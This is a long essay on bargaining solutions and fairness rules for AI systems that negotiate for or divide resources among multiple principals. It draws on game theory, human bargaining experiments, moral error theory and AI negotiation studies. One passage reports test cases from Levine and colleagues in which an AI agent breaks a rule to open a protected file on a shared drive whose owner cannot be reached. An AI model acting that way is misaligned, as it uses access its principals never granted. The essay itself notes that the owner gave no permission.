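Disagreement about rules can lead to bad outcomes even when every developer wants its AI to cooperate. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) consider companies that train AI systems separately and then deploy them to negotiate with each other. Each company chooses a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the group as a whole.

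In one game, two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Maximising the sum of utilities selects Bach, and the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky. Maximising the Nash product selects a fair coin toss between the two, which gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Their product is 4.5, compared with 4 if both always choose Bach or both always choose Stravinsky. Two AI systems that follow different rules can therefore both end up with nothing, although each is trying to be fair.

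Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four simulated environments. Two, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky and a coin game in which cooperation benefits one player more. The agents used learning methods designed in earlier research to encourage cooperation. To avoid favouring one idea of fairness, Stastny and colleagues scored each result by whichever of the welfare functions rated it highest.

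Separately trained agents typically cooperated where there was one obvious way to do so. In the other two environments, their performance dropped slightly when they followed the same welfare function and sharply when they followed different ones. In the unequal coin game, some agents also mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished a partner for taking extra coins that an inequality-averse rule would have allowed.

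Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. If an agent detected its partner following a different rule from the set, it picked again at random, and it punished only behaviour that no rule in the set could explain. Coordination now failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common.

However, flexible agents are easier to exploit. If the first player accepts either Bach or Stravinsky and the second insists on Stravinsky, the first player gets 2 when it might have got 4. Each developer therefore has a reason to leave flexibility to the other's AI, and if both do, the original failure returns. With probabilistic refusal, an agent can accept another rule most of the time without making it profitable for the other agent to insist.

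The experiments assume that the agents know each other's rewards and share an accurate model of their environment. Stastny and colleagues suggest training future agents to discuss the axioms behind their rules. DiGiovanni and colleagues later proposed a renegotiation procedure that doesn't require agreement on a rule, but it guarantees each principal only its lowest efficient payoff. Principals who build one shared AI avoid clashes between separate systems, but they have to agree on a rule before they build it.

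### How people divide gains

Experiments can show which rules people are likely to accept without being told to. In 1974 Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen tested Nash's axioms on 30 pairs of people, with each pair bargaining face to face in one of three tasks. The table compares their agreements with the outcomes given by three rules, treating each person's utility as equal to their money. All amounts are in cents.

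| Task | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains in money | What every pair agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide $1 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Divide $1, but the second person can get at most 60 cents | 50 and 50 | 62.5 and 37.5 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Divide 60 chips, worth 2 cents each to the first person and 1 cent each to the second | 60 and 30 | 60 and 30 | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |

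The cap had no effect, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. The chips had a large effect, which violates scale invariance. The pairs compared their gains in money and made them equal, even though this reduced their total from a possible $1.20 to 80 cents. All pairs allocated everything available, so their agreements were Pareto-optimal.

These results don't refute scale invariance conclusively, since utility may not be proportional to money. In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf dealt with this problem by having participants divide lottery tickets. Each person's share of the tickets was their chance of winning their own prize. Someone who can win only a fixed prize or nothing has a utility proportional to the chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. Any scale-invariant, symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule must therefore divide the tickets equally, however different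 the prizes are.

In one version the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Participants who knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally. When each participant knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got more tickets. The average agreement was between an equal division and the 75–25 division that would have given them equal expected winnings. In some versions, Roth and Malouf also capped one person's share of the tickets at 60%, which made little difference when the prizes were equal.

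Participants reached different agreements when they knew each other's prizes, even though the utilities were the same. This is evidence against welfarism, because no rule based only on utilities can explain the difference. In 1982 Roth and Keith Murnighan varied who knew what about the prizes, which were $20 and $5. When the person with the $5 prize knew both prizes, agreements clustered around two focal points, equal chances and equal expected winnings, and some pairs failed to agree at all.

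Bargainers were influenced by arguments for equal payoffs when the payoffs were in money, but not when they were in an unfamiliar currency. In a 1981 experiment by Roth, Malouf and Murnighan, participants knew how many chips each prize contained but not what the other person's chips were worth. They mostly ignored the chips and divided the lottery tickets about equally.

Recent experiments also raise doubts about scale invariance, but their results differ on other axioms. Noemí Navarro and Róbert Veszteg reported in 2020 that the results of free-form bargaining supported Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity, but contradicted scale invariance. Participants most often agreed on an equal division, and some accepted one even when they could have had more without an agreement. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both predicted the results poorly.

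Fabio Galeotti, Maria Montero and Anders Poulsen found in 2019 that people avoided an equal division if an alternative was better for both. Many pairs also gave up an equal and efficient division for an unequal one with higher total earnings. Adding options made compromises more popular, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. So equality is a strong focal point, but people will depart from it if it reduces earnings enough.

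People also refuse unfair offers. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982, one person proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Across many experiments, responders rarely reject offers of 40% or more, and they reject about half of offers below 20%. A proposer who demands 85% can therefore expect to get about 43% on average, less than from an equal offer. But responders usually accept a demand for 60%, whereas Yudkowsky's policy would refuse it slightly more than one time in six.

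### Acceptance and justification

These results are more useful for predicting whether principals will accept an AI's recommendation than for deciding what it should recommend. If hospitals P and Q can both see that the Nash solution lets P treat three times as many patients as Q, Q will probably object, and a proof about utility scales is unlikely to persuade it. Developers who want a scale-invariant rule should explain before the talks why the rule doesn't compare the principals' gains.

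The behaviour of Navarro and Veszteg's participants also shows why an AI shouldn't simply copy people. A principal that accepts less than its best alternative because an equal split is customary has made a mistake, unless it values equality that much. If it does, its utility function should include this preference, and the AI will take it into account under any rule.

Parties can reasonably compare their gains in money, and prefer equal ones, when money is worth about as much to one as to the other, as it probably was for Nydegger and Owen's participants. But their experiment didn't test scale invariance on parties who lack that common measure. It also didn't test how large firms or states bargain, since two people who divide a dollar face to face have little to gain by appearing greedy.

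### Language models and other AI negotiators

Negotiation between AI models adds another source of inequality, because the result can depend on how well each principal writes instructions. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating language models, and then ran well over 100,000 negotiations between the models. Warm agents tended to do better, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Two principals in identical positions could thus get different results, which violates symmetry. This is a reason to have a shared AI apply an agreed rule instead of having separate models negotiate.

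Developers can train models to reach agreements more reliably. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight language model. They generated 1,100 dilemmas, such as who should get a hospital's last ventilator, and 25 pairs of opposing roles, such as minimising costs and maximising quality. The copies had up to seven turns to agree on a plan. A second language model decided whether they had agreed and scored the final plan from 0 to 5, with 0 for failure to agree. Only one copy learned during each negotiation.

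Anantaprayoon and colleagues tested the trained model on 100 new conflicts and 100 open-ended questions. It resolved conflicts substantially better than a model trained without negotiation. Both models were also trained to meet a general standard called "collective agency", which rewards plans that expand knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, and they did about equally well on it. This standard doesn't measure how much each side gained, so the model could score well even if one role made all the concessions. The experiment shows that training can improve agreement, but it doesn't show whether the agreements were fair to both sides.

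Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, aim directly at the Nash solution using a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a proposed pair of utilities. In the last steps, the method pushes the proposal towards a higher Nash product and away from results that leave either party below their disagreement utility. All its proposals gave both parties at least that utility. The proposals achieved 99.45% of the available Nash efficiency on artificial problems. On two collections of human negotiations, they achieved 54.24% for CaSiNo, in which people divide camping supplies, and 88.67% for Deal or No Deal, in which they divide objects such as books and hats.

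Singh and colleagues report that models trained to imitate the human negotiators did 20 to 60 percentage points worse. They attribute this to those negotiators often accepting early agreements well below the Pareto frontier. People can miss gains when they bargain over several goods and the sides have different priorities, even though they may allocate every cent when dividing a dollar. An AI that learns to negotiate from human transcripts is likely to learn these mistakes along with the customs that make agreements acceptable.

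AI can also propose a settlement to a group without negotiating for anyone. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that drafts statements of a group's common ground. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts and chooses one by a voting rule. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in total, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Because the system uses only rankings, it doesn't need a common utility scale or a disagreement point, but it can't account for how much each person gains.

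*Bargaining Over Bias* considers stakeholders who must agree on fairness settings for an AI system, including how large a disparity between groups to allow and how much accuracy to give up. In simulations with 20 artificial stakeholders and 150 rounds, requiring unanimity never produced an agreement. A procedure that first used medians to narrow the range of settings and then applied Nash bargaining produced an agreement in every round. Its welfare score was 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone.

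That score is the sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction, which the Nash solution isn't designed to maximise. Singh and colleagues judge proposals by the Nash product, which favours methods designed to maximise it. Choosing either score means taking a position on which rule is best, so firms A and B could each choose a benchmark that supports their own side.

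## Whether the choice can be justified without moral facts

Whichever rule the developers choose, the firm that would have done better under another one can call the choice arbitrary. This complaint can mean several things:

- Units: the division depends on how someone wrote down the principals' utilities.
- Inputs: the division depends on who counts as a principal, on the disagreement point or on the bargaining weights, and someone set these without a good reason.
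- Rule: another rule would divide the time differently given the same inputs, and nothing shows that it is worse.

Scale invariance resolves the complaint about units, but it doesn't determine which rule to use, because Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky both satisfy it and divide the machine time differently. It doesn't determine the inputs either. If firm B has its own system, the axioms don't determine whether that system belongs in the disagreement point, because they apply to a point that is already given. Bargaining weights allow even more freedom. For any share x between 0 and 1, the weighted Nash solution gives A that share if we set A's weight to x/(2 − x), so scale invariance alone excludes none of these divisions.

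People who believe in moral facts can hope that those facts determine which inputs and which bargaining rule to use, but an error theorist needs a different standard or must do without one.

### Axioms as conditions of rational agreement

One response is that the axioms describe what rational parties would agree on and make no moral claims, so an error theorist can accept them. This defense works for scale invariance, which follows from what utility numbers mean, and fairly well for Pareto optimality, since neither party wants to waste possible gains. Symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives are harder to defend this way.

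In 1950 Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. In 1953 he called this a mistake, because skill at fooling an opponent shouldn't matter among fully rational people. He then took symmetry to mean that the mathematical description of the problem already includes every difference between the parties that affects the result. This isn't a moral claim, but it can be false. In Rubinstein's model, for example, the more patient party does better, but neither the feasible set nor the disagreement point reflects patience.

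Thomas Schelling argued in 1959 that rationality doesn't require symmetry. Suppose custom gives two thirds of a shared machine to whichever firm applied first. If each firm expects the other to follow the custom, neither can do better by holding out for half. Harsanyi held that a rational party can't expect an equally rational opponent to make a concession that it would refuse in the opponent's place. But the custom gives the firms a reason for their expectations, so Harsanyi's argument works only if we assume rational people ignore customs.

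Symmetry becomes a position on what the principals can claim from one another when an AI uses it to make a recommendation. The AI must then ignore who paid for the system and who needs it most, unless someone has already included those facts in the utilities, the disagreement point or the weights.

Nash defended independence of irrelevant alternatives by arguing that if two firms would agree to give A two thirds of the time, they should also be willing to agree first to rule out some of the other divisions. Those divisions would then no longer matter, and the firms should still settle on two thirds. However, B might agree to rule out every division that gives A more than two thirds and then object that A is getting the most it could. The argument works only if B may not base a new claim on the smaller set of options, which is what the axiom was supposed to establish.

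Nash gave a better defence of independence of irrelevant alternatives in 1953. He argued that negotiators compare a proposed deal with small changes to it, so only options close to the final agreement affect the result. This describes some negotiations well. But Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's procedure leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when it allows every revision of claims, so whether the axiom holds depends on how people negotiate, and it is not a general requirement of rationality.

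Both axioms can therefore be justified without moral facts if they describe real negotiators who follow a suitable procedure. An AI whose principals are not negotiating that way needs another reason to use the axioms.

### Gauthier's derivation from self-interest

David Gauthier made the most ambitious attempt to derive fair terms from non-moral premises. In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979) he argued that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice, and *Morals by Agreement* (1986) gives the full derivation. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) summarises his case for keeping agreements. Gauthier argues that "constrained maximizers", who accept moral constraints, end up better off even by selfish standards than "straightforward maximizers", who accept none, because over time others exclude straightforward maximizers from some opportunities to cooperate.

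Gauthier's rule for choosing the terms of an agreement makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. For two parties, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Gauthier argued that equally rational people can't expect one another to make a larger relative concession than they would make themselves. Zeuthen instead compared the risk of breakdown each party would accept, which leads to the Nash solution. So equal rationality doesn't determine which measure of concession the parties should equalise.

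The starting point matters just as much, because bargaining is likely to carry any unfairness in the initial position into the outcome, as Lehning notes in *Right Constraints?*. Gauthier therefore refused to start from what the parties could get by fighting or making threats. His "Lockean proviso" prohibits bettering one's own situation through interaction that leaves someone else worse off than they would be in one's absence.

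Suppose Alice would have a payoff of 0 if Bob did not exist. Bob's threat to harm her would give payoffs of (−60, 35), which violates the proviso because it leaves her worse off than she would be without him. Acting in his own interest would give (0, 41), which is allowed. Bargaining therefore starts from (0, 41), and Alice gets 29.5 instead of the 2.5 she would get if it started from the threat.

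The proviso looks like a moral rule against exploitation, and it applies before the bargain that is supposed to produce morality. Gauthier replies that rational people have a practical reason to accept it. A slave might promise to work in return for an end to the beatings, but would have no reason to keep the promise once nobody could beat him. Gauthier argues that terms based on coercion tend to be unstable and survive only with the help of ideology, historical accident or unequal technology.

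This reply is convincing when the parties are about equally strong, or when the weaker party may become stronger. If Bob's advantage is permanent, he loses 27 by giving up his threat and may gain nothing in return. Self-interest then doesn't support the proviso, and Gauthier seems to need a moral premise after all.

The proviso can also fail to identify a single starting point. Suppose Alice and Bob need the same water. If Bob takes it, Alice gets 0 and he gets 41. If Alice takes it, she gets 30 and Bob gets 25. Alone, Alice would get 30 and Bob would get 41, so whoever takes the water is no better off than they would be without the other, and the proviso seems to permit either of them to take it. With cooperation still worth 100 in total, Alice ends up with 29.5 if Bob takes the water and 52.5 if she does. To choose between these results, we would need a rule about who owns the water.

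Hurley's review of Gauthier's *Rational Deliberation* describes how Gauthier's later essays reject his earlier view that an action is rational only if it maximises the agent's own benefit, and hold instead that rational people aim together at Pareto-optimal outcomes. Gauthier also came to think that morality, like friendship, supplies reasons of its own, and that someone who responds only to personal benefit is not a true cooperator. He kept the ban on making oneself better off by making others worse off. He still used his bargaining rule to explain what fairness requires, but he allowed alternatives whose outcomes were relatively efficient and relatively fair. The later theory is more plausible as an account of how moral people think, but it offers less to anyone hoping to derive fairness from self-interest alone.

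### Rawls and Barry on bargaining power

John Rawls thought that a division based on the parties' power to threaten each other was not a conception of justice at all. In *A Theory of Justice*, he criticised an example that the philosopher Richard Braithwaite had published in 1955. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet in neighbouring flats, and they can practise only at the same hour. Each most prefers to play alone. Matthew would rather they both played than neither did, while Luke would rather have silence. Matthew therefore loses less if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's solution gives him more than 60% of the evenings. Rawls objected that tolerating noise does not entitle Matthew to extra time.

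Rawls's alternative removes bargaining power by having people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. But the veil alone doesn't determine which rule they choose. Suppose representatives of A and B don't know which firm they represent, consider both equally likely, and accept our original utility scales as comparable. If they maximise expected utility, as Harsanyi proposed, they give A 75% of the time. If they protect whichever firm does worse, as Rawls proposed, they give A 62%.

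The political philosopher Brian Barry broadened the criticism in *Theories of Justice* (1989). He distinguished justice as mutual advantage, under which people accept constraints because they gain from them, from justice as impartiality, under which people look for terms that everyone could reasonably accept. If justice were only mutual advantage, people with nothing to offer and no power to cause trouble would have no claims. Gauthier accepted much of this consequence for his own theory, writing that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

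Defenders of mutual advantage reply that impartial terms may give powerful parties no reason to take part. Under the ROSE value, for example, Bob gains nothing by cooperating with Alice. Barry answered that people want to act in ways they can justify to others. His opponents object that this assumes the moral motive a theory of justice should explain.

An error theorist doesn't have to decide which account of justice is correct. They can ask instead whether the principals want to justify their conduct to one another. Some do, and an appeal to impartiality will work with them. A developer has to offer the others terms that leave them better off than refusing would.

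### Whether utilities contain enough information

The economist John Roemer raised an objection that applies even when nobody makes threats. He argued that axiomatic bargaining theory, as economists usually apply it to justice, uses only the combinations of utility that the parties can reach and ignores the resources available and the parties' preferences over them.

Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel showed in 1984 that many people care about the missing information. They asked participants how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. In one version, the men need a vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith gets 50 from either. In another version, the numbers describe how much each man enjoys the fruit, measured by what he would pay for it.

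If we treat the numbers as utilities and assume that disagreement leaves both men with nothing, the two versions are the same bargaining problem. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, so each man gets 800 units. The Nash solution and the equally weighted sum give Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, for 1,200 and 600 units. When the men needed the vitamin, 82% of participants chose the equal outcome and 2% chose the unequal one. When the men merely liked the fruit, 28% chose the equal outcome and 35% chose the unequal one.

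Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, shares Roemer's doubts about bargaining theory but disputes one of his arguments. Roemer proved that a set of axioms meant to express equality of resources implies equality of welfare. In the story he used to motivate one axiom, Andrea and Bob (a different Bob from ours) get different amounts of utility from corn because their endorphin levels differ. If endorphins count as a hidden resource, equalising resources seems to require compensating the person with the lower level.

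Scanlon objects that the axioms already measure shares by utility, so a person who cares about equal resources would have no reason to accept them. For example, one axiom requires that nobody's utility fall when total resources grow, whereas a defender of equal resources would require that nobody's bundle shrink. Scanlon also gives an example in which compensating people for low utility would be odd. A strict religion may make its followers feel guilty, but they follow it because they think it is right and would not regard their guilt as bad luck for which others should compensate them.

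Roemer and Scanlon agree that a theory of justice needs the "names" of goods, meaning it must consider which goods people receive, not only how much utility they get from them. Scanlon suggests starting from interests people share, such as food, shelter, education and the freedom to practise a religion.

A defender of bargaining theory can reply that developers can include these facts in the inputs. For example, developers can give a hospital that treats urgent cases a larger bargaining weight, or set aside enough machine time for those cases and let the hospitals bargain over the rest. This makes the rule usable, but the defender then concedes most of Roemer's point, since developers have to look beyond utilities to choose the weights. Error theorists can also use Scanlon's approach, because principals who share an interest in security or health can agree on a list of goods to protect without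 believing that moral facts determine what belongs on it.

### Fairness as an evolved norm

In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), Binmore explains fairness instead of trying to prove that it binds everyone. He follows John Mackie, whose *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) is the classic defence of moral error theory. Mackie thought that understanding morality required facts from anthropology and theorems from game theory.

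Binmore starts with people who deal with each other repeatedly and have no outside authority to enforce their agreements. They can still cooperate, because anyone who cheats today risks losing the benefits of cooperation later. If they care enough about the future, every feasible outcome that they all prefer to their current situation is an equilibrium. Because of this result, known as the folk theorem of game theory, groups have far too many stable arrangements to choose from. According to Binmore, fairness norms evolved because they allowed groups to settle on an efficient arrangement without fighting.

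He argues that the norm evolved from food sharing within families and took the form of a proportional solution, in which each person's gain is proportional to a "social index", a measure of how much the group thinks that person deserves. He cites hunter-gatherer societies from the Kalahari to Greenland, which tolerate no bosses and share food, especially meat, very equally. In his theory, the sense of fairness is innate, while culture determines the indices.

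Binmore expects the indices to change until the proportional solution matches the Nash solution. For firms A and B this happens when B's index is about 0.87 times A's, since their utilities under Nash are 0.577 and 0.667. Suppose B then acquires a system of its own worth 0.5. With the old indices, A's share of the machine time falls to 35%. As the indices adapt, it rises to the 41% that A would get under Nash. In the long run, people get what their bargaining power would have given them anyway, so the norm makes a difference mainly after circumstances change.

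Binmore says that norms would have been utilitarian, maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities, if an outside authority had been able to enforce agreements. An AI that could hold its principals to an agreement would be such an authority, so his theory doesn't clearly recommend that it use the egalitarian rule, even though people's sense of fairness may still favour that rule.

Other evolutionary accounts disagree about the details. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, criticises Binmore for assuming that people care only about themselves. He argues that cooperation among selfish hunter-gatherers would have required them to monitor one another very reliably, which makes it hard to explain why intuitions about justice evolved at all. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* derives each individual's share of the gains from partner choice. Individuals can leave for other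 partners, so their alternatives determine how much they receive.

Small changes in assumptions can also change which rule evolves. In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues model people who usually choose the best response but sometimes depart from it. The egalitarian solution becomes the long-run norm if people's intentions bias these departures, but a different rule emerges if they don't.

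Even a correct evolutionary explanation would not show that anyone ought to follow the norm, and Binmore accepts this. He calls his defence of fairness entirely pragmatic and compares fairness norms to tools that people find in a toolbox. He also says that a different evolutionary history would have produced a different norm. In practice, an AI's principals need to know whether a norm that evolved for sharing meat among a few dozen people also works for sharing a powerful AI among states.

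### Rules as conventions

Others compare choosing a bargaining rule to choosing which side of the road to drive on. Neither side is correct, but everyone has a reason to use the same one. Gilbert Harman argued in 1975 that morality rests on an implicit agreement of this kind. He thought this explained why most people consider it worse to harm someone than to refuse help. Rich and poor both benefit from a ban on harm, but the rich would not agree to a strong duty to help.

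Harman's example also shows the weakness of this view. If the terms reflect what the rich were willing to accept, the poor may follow them only because they have no better option. A conventionalist can reply that the poor could renegotiate once they had more power, but this confirms that power determines the terms.

Conventionalists also disagree about which bargaining solution to use. Peter Vanderschraaf defends the egalitarian solution in *Strategic Justice*. *Convention correlation and consistency* (2021) supports his criticism of the usual arguments for the Nash solution but finds potential weaknesses in his case for the egalitarian one.

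A convention gives people a reason to follow it once others do, but much less reason before then. The principals of a new AI may have no established convention to follow. They still have a reason to want one, because separately trained AI systems may follow incompatible norms, as Stastny and colleagues warn.

### The error theorist's options

If there are no moral facts, an AI can't violate one, whether it uses the Nash solution or picks a rule by tossing a coin. An arbitrary choice is then a defect only if it conflicts with what the principals or the developers want.

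Dependence on units is a defect by the principals' standards, because it gives each of them a reason to rescale its reports and a firm could lose machine time because of a meaningless change. An arbitrary choice of rule may be much less serious. Under the four main rules, A's utility ranges from 0.618 to 0.75 and B's from 0.5 to 0.618, while both get nothing without an agreement. Each firm therefore loses far more if they fail to choose a rule than if they choose the one it likes least.

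The inputs can matter much more. Alice gets between 2.5 and 59, depending on how a rule treats Bob's threat. With that much at stake, she has good reason to reject an arbitrary choice, and she can explain why without appealing to moral facts.

Error theorists must also be careful with the claim that rationality requires a bargaining rule. Many of them reject moral facts because such facts would give people reasons for action regardless of what they want, and the same objection would apply to a requirement of rationality that held regardless of what people want. They can more safely claim that if the principals want a division that doesn't depend on the units used to measure utility, they have a reason to use a scale-invariant rule. A principal that doesn't care whether the AI treats related problems consistently has no such reason to accept independence of irrelevant alternatives.

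They also disagree about whether to keep using words like "fair":

- Abolitionists would drop moral language. Developers would then present a bargaining rule simply as terms that the principals prefer to having no agreement.
- Fictionalists, such as Richard Joyce, would keep moral language as a useful fiction, because people who think in moral terms find it easier to resist temptation. This could help principals to honour an agreement after it turns against them. But developers who called a rule fair without believing it would mislead any principal who took them literally.
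- Reformers would give the words a new meaning. "Fair" could mean "in line with standards that all the principals accept", and the AI could then say truthfully whether a division was fair.

The reformers' proposal seems most suitable for an AI, because the principals can check its claims. It doesn't help when the principals share no standard that favours one rule over another. The developers could then ask them to accept a random choice among the proposed rules, but the principals would first have to agree on which rules to include.

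### Principals and designers

These arguments work best for principals who bargain for themselves. If A and B both sign a contract, a developer can tell each of them that they gain by their own standards, and nobody has to claim that the contract is morally correct.

A designer who runs a bargaining solution on other people's behalf can't use this justification. Suppose the designer of our firms' AI must decide whether the third firm, C, counts as a principal. The Nash solution gives C 40% of the time if C counts and an agreement needs all three firms' consent, but C gets nothing if it doesn't count. A and B may both accept a bargain between the two of them, but C never agreed to be left out.

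The same problem arises when a designer chooses the disagreement point for the users of a public system. Users who can't realistically refuse the system can't change that point by negotiating. The designer's claim that rational people would agree to the result is then only a claim about what follows from inputs the designer chose.

A designer who is an error theorist can still have reasons for these choices. Excluded parties may protest, go to court or support a competitor. The designer may also care about them, and wanting people to have a say doesn't require believing in moral facts. But the designer should then admit to having chosen the inputs, and not present the result as a finding of bargaining theory.

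Designers can give up some of this control by letting the affected people choose their own representatives and by publishing the disagreement point so that those representatives can dispute it. Scanlon's view of institutions supports this approach. He thinks institutions play a fundamental part in determining which outcomes are just, and are more than an imperfect means of reaching an outcome we could identify without them. Designers would still have some discretion under this procedure, because someone has to decide who counts as affected.

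### Hypothetical agreement as a guide for AI

Some proposals for AI rely on what people would agree to, because an AI can't consult everyone before each decision. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take as their ideal the agreement that rational, fully informed parties would reach. It must be free from deception, manipulation and coercion, and leave everyone better off than their best outside option. They suggest measuring the quality of an arrangement by the Nash product of the parties' gains over a non-cooperative baseline.

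Finding this ideal agreement takes too much effort in most cases, so the AI chooses among methods that take less. It can follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation between the people affected. For important new problems, it can ask those people to negotiate in person. The AI picks the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting the effort the method requires.

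The earlier complaint about units also applies to this formula. Suppose that under an existing rule the AI divides machine time equally between A and B, for a product of 0.354. Simulating a negotiation would find the Nash solution, with a product of 0.385, but would cost 0.05 more. The improvement is 0.031, so the AI follows the rule. If we double B's utilities, the improvement becomes 0.063 and the AI simulates the negotiation, although nobody's preferences have changed. Subtracting the cost from the logarithm of the product would avoid this, because doubling B's utilities would then add the same constant to every method's score.

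Levine and colleagues tested whether prompts could make language models use these methods. Their main test had 120 easy and 120 hard cases that an AI agent might face. In the hard cases, the agent had to break a common rule to benefit everyone. For example, it might need a protected file on a shared drive when nobody can reach the research collaborator who owns the file. In the easy cases, breaking the rule would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone.

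| Prompt | Accuracy | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without explicit reasoning | Reasonably high, but lower on hard cases | Very short |
| Follow the relevant rules | High on easy cases, low on hard ones | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect on both | Longest |
| Choose between rules and negotiation first | High on easy cases, better than rules alone on hard ones | In between |

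Choosing a method first helped most with o4-mini, the smallest of the four models. The experiment shows that prompts can make models spend more effort on unusual cases. It provides little evidence that people would accept the answers, because Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and labelled the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal as their standard. A prompt that told models to simulate a negotiation was therefore likely to produce answers that matched the labels. Levine and colleagues call for tests with a wider and more representative range of cases.

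The proposal also leaves the choice of rule and inputs open. Levine and colleagues describe the Nash product as only one compelling option for defining the ideal, and mention equalising the parties' shares of their largest possible gains as another. The formula does not specify which harms the non-cooperative baseline may include. If the baseline includes the results of earlier coercion, an agreement that nobody is forced to accept can still reward the party that used force. Gauthier introduced his proviso to prevent this.

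The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract and binds nobody. The objection also applies to the missing collaborator, who never gave permission to open the file. But an AI can treat the simulated negotiation as a prediction of what the collaborator would say. That prediction can be right or wrong without moral facts, and the collaborator can correct it later. Levine and colleagues' example of a noisy party is safer. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have actually consented to a late New Year's Eve celebration, so the AI only has to know about their agreement, not imagine one.
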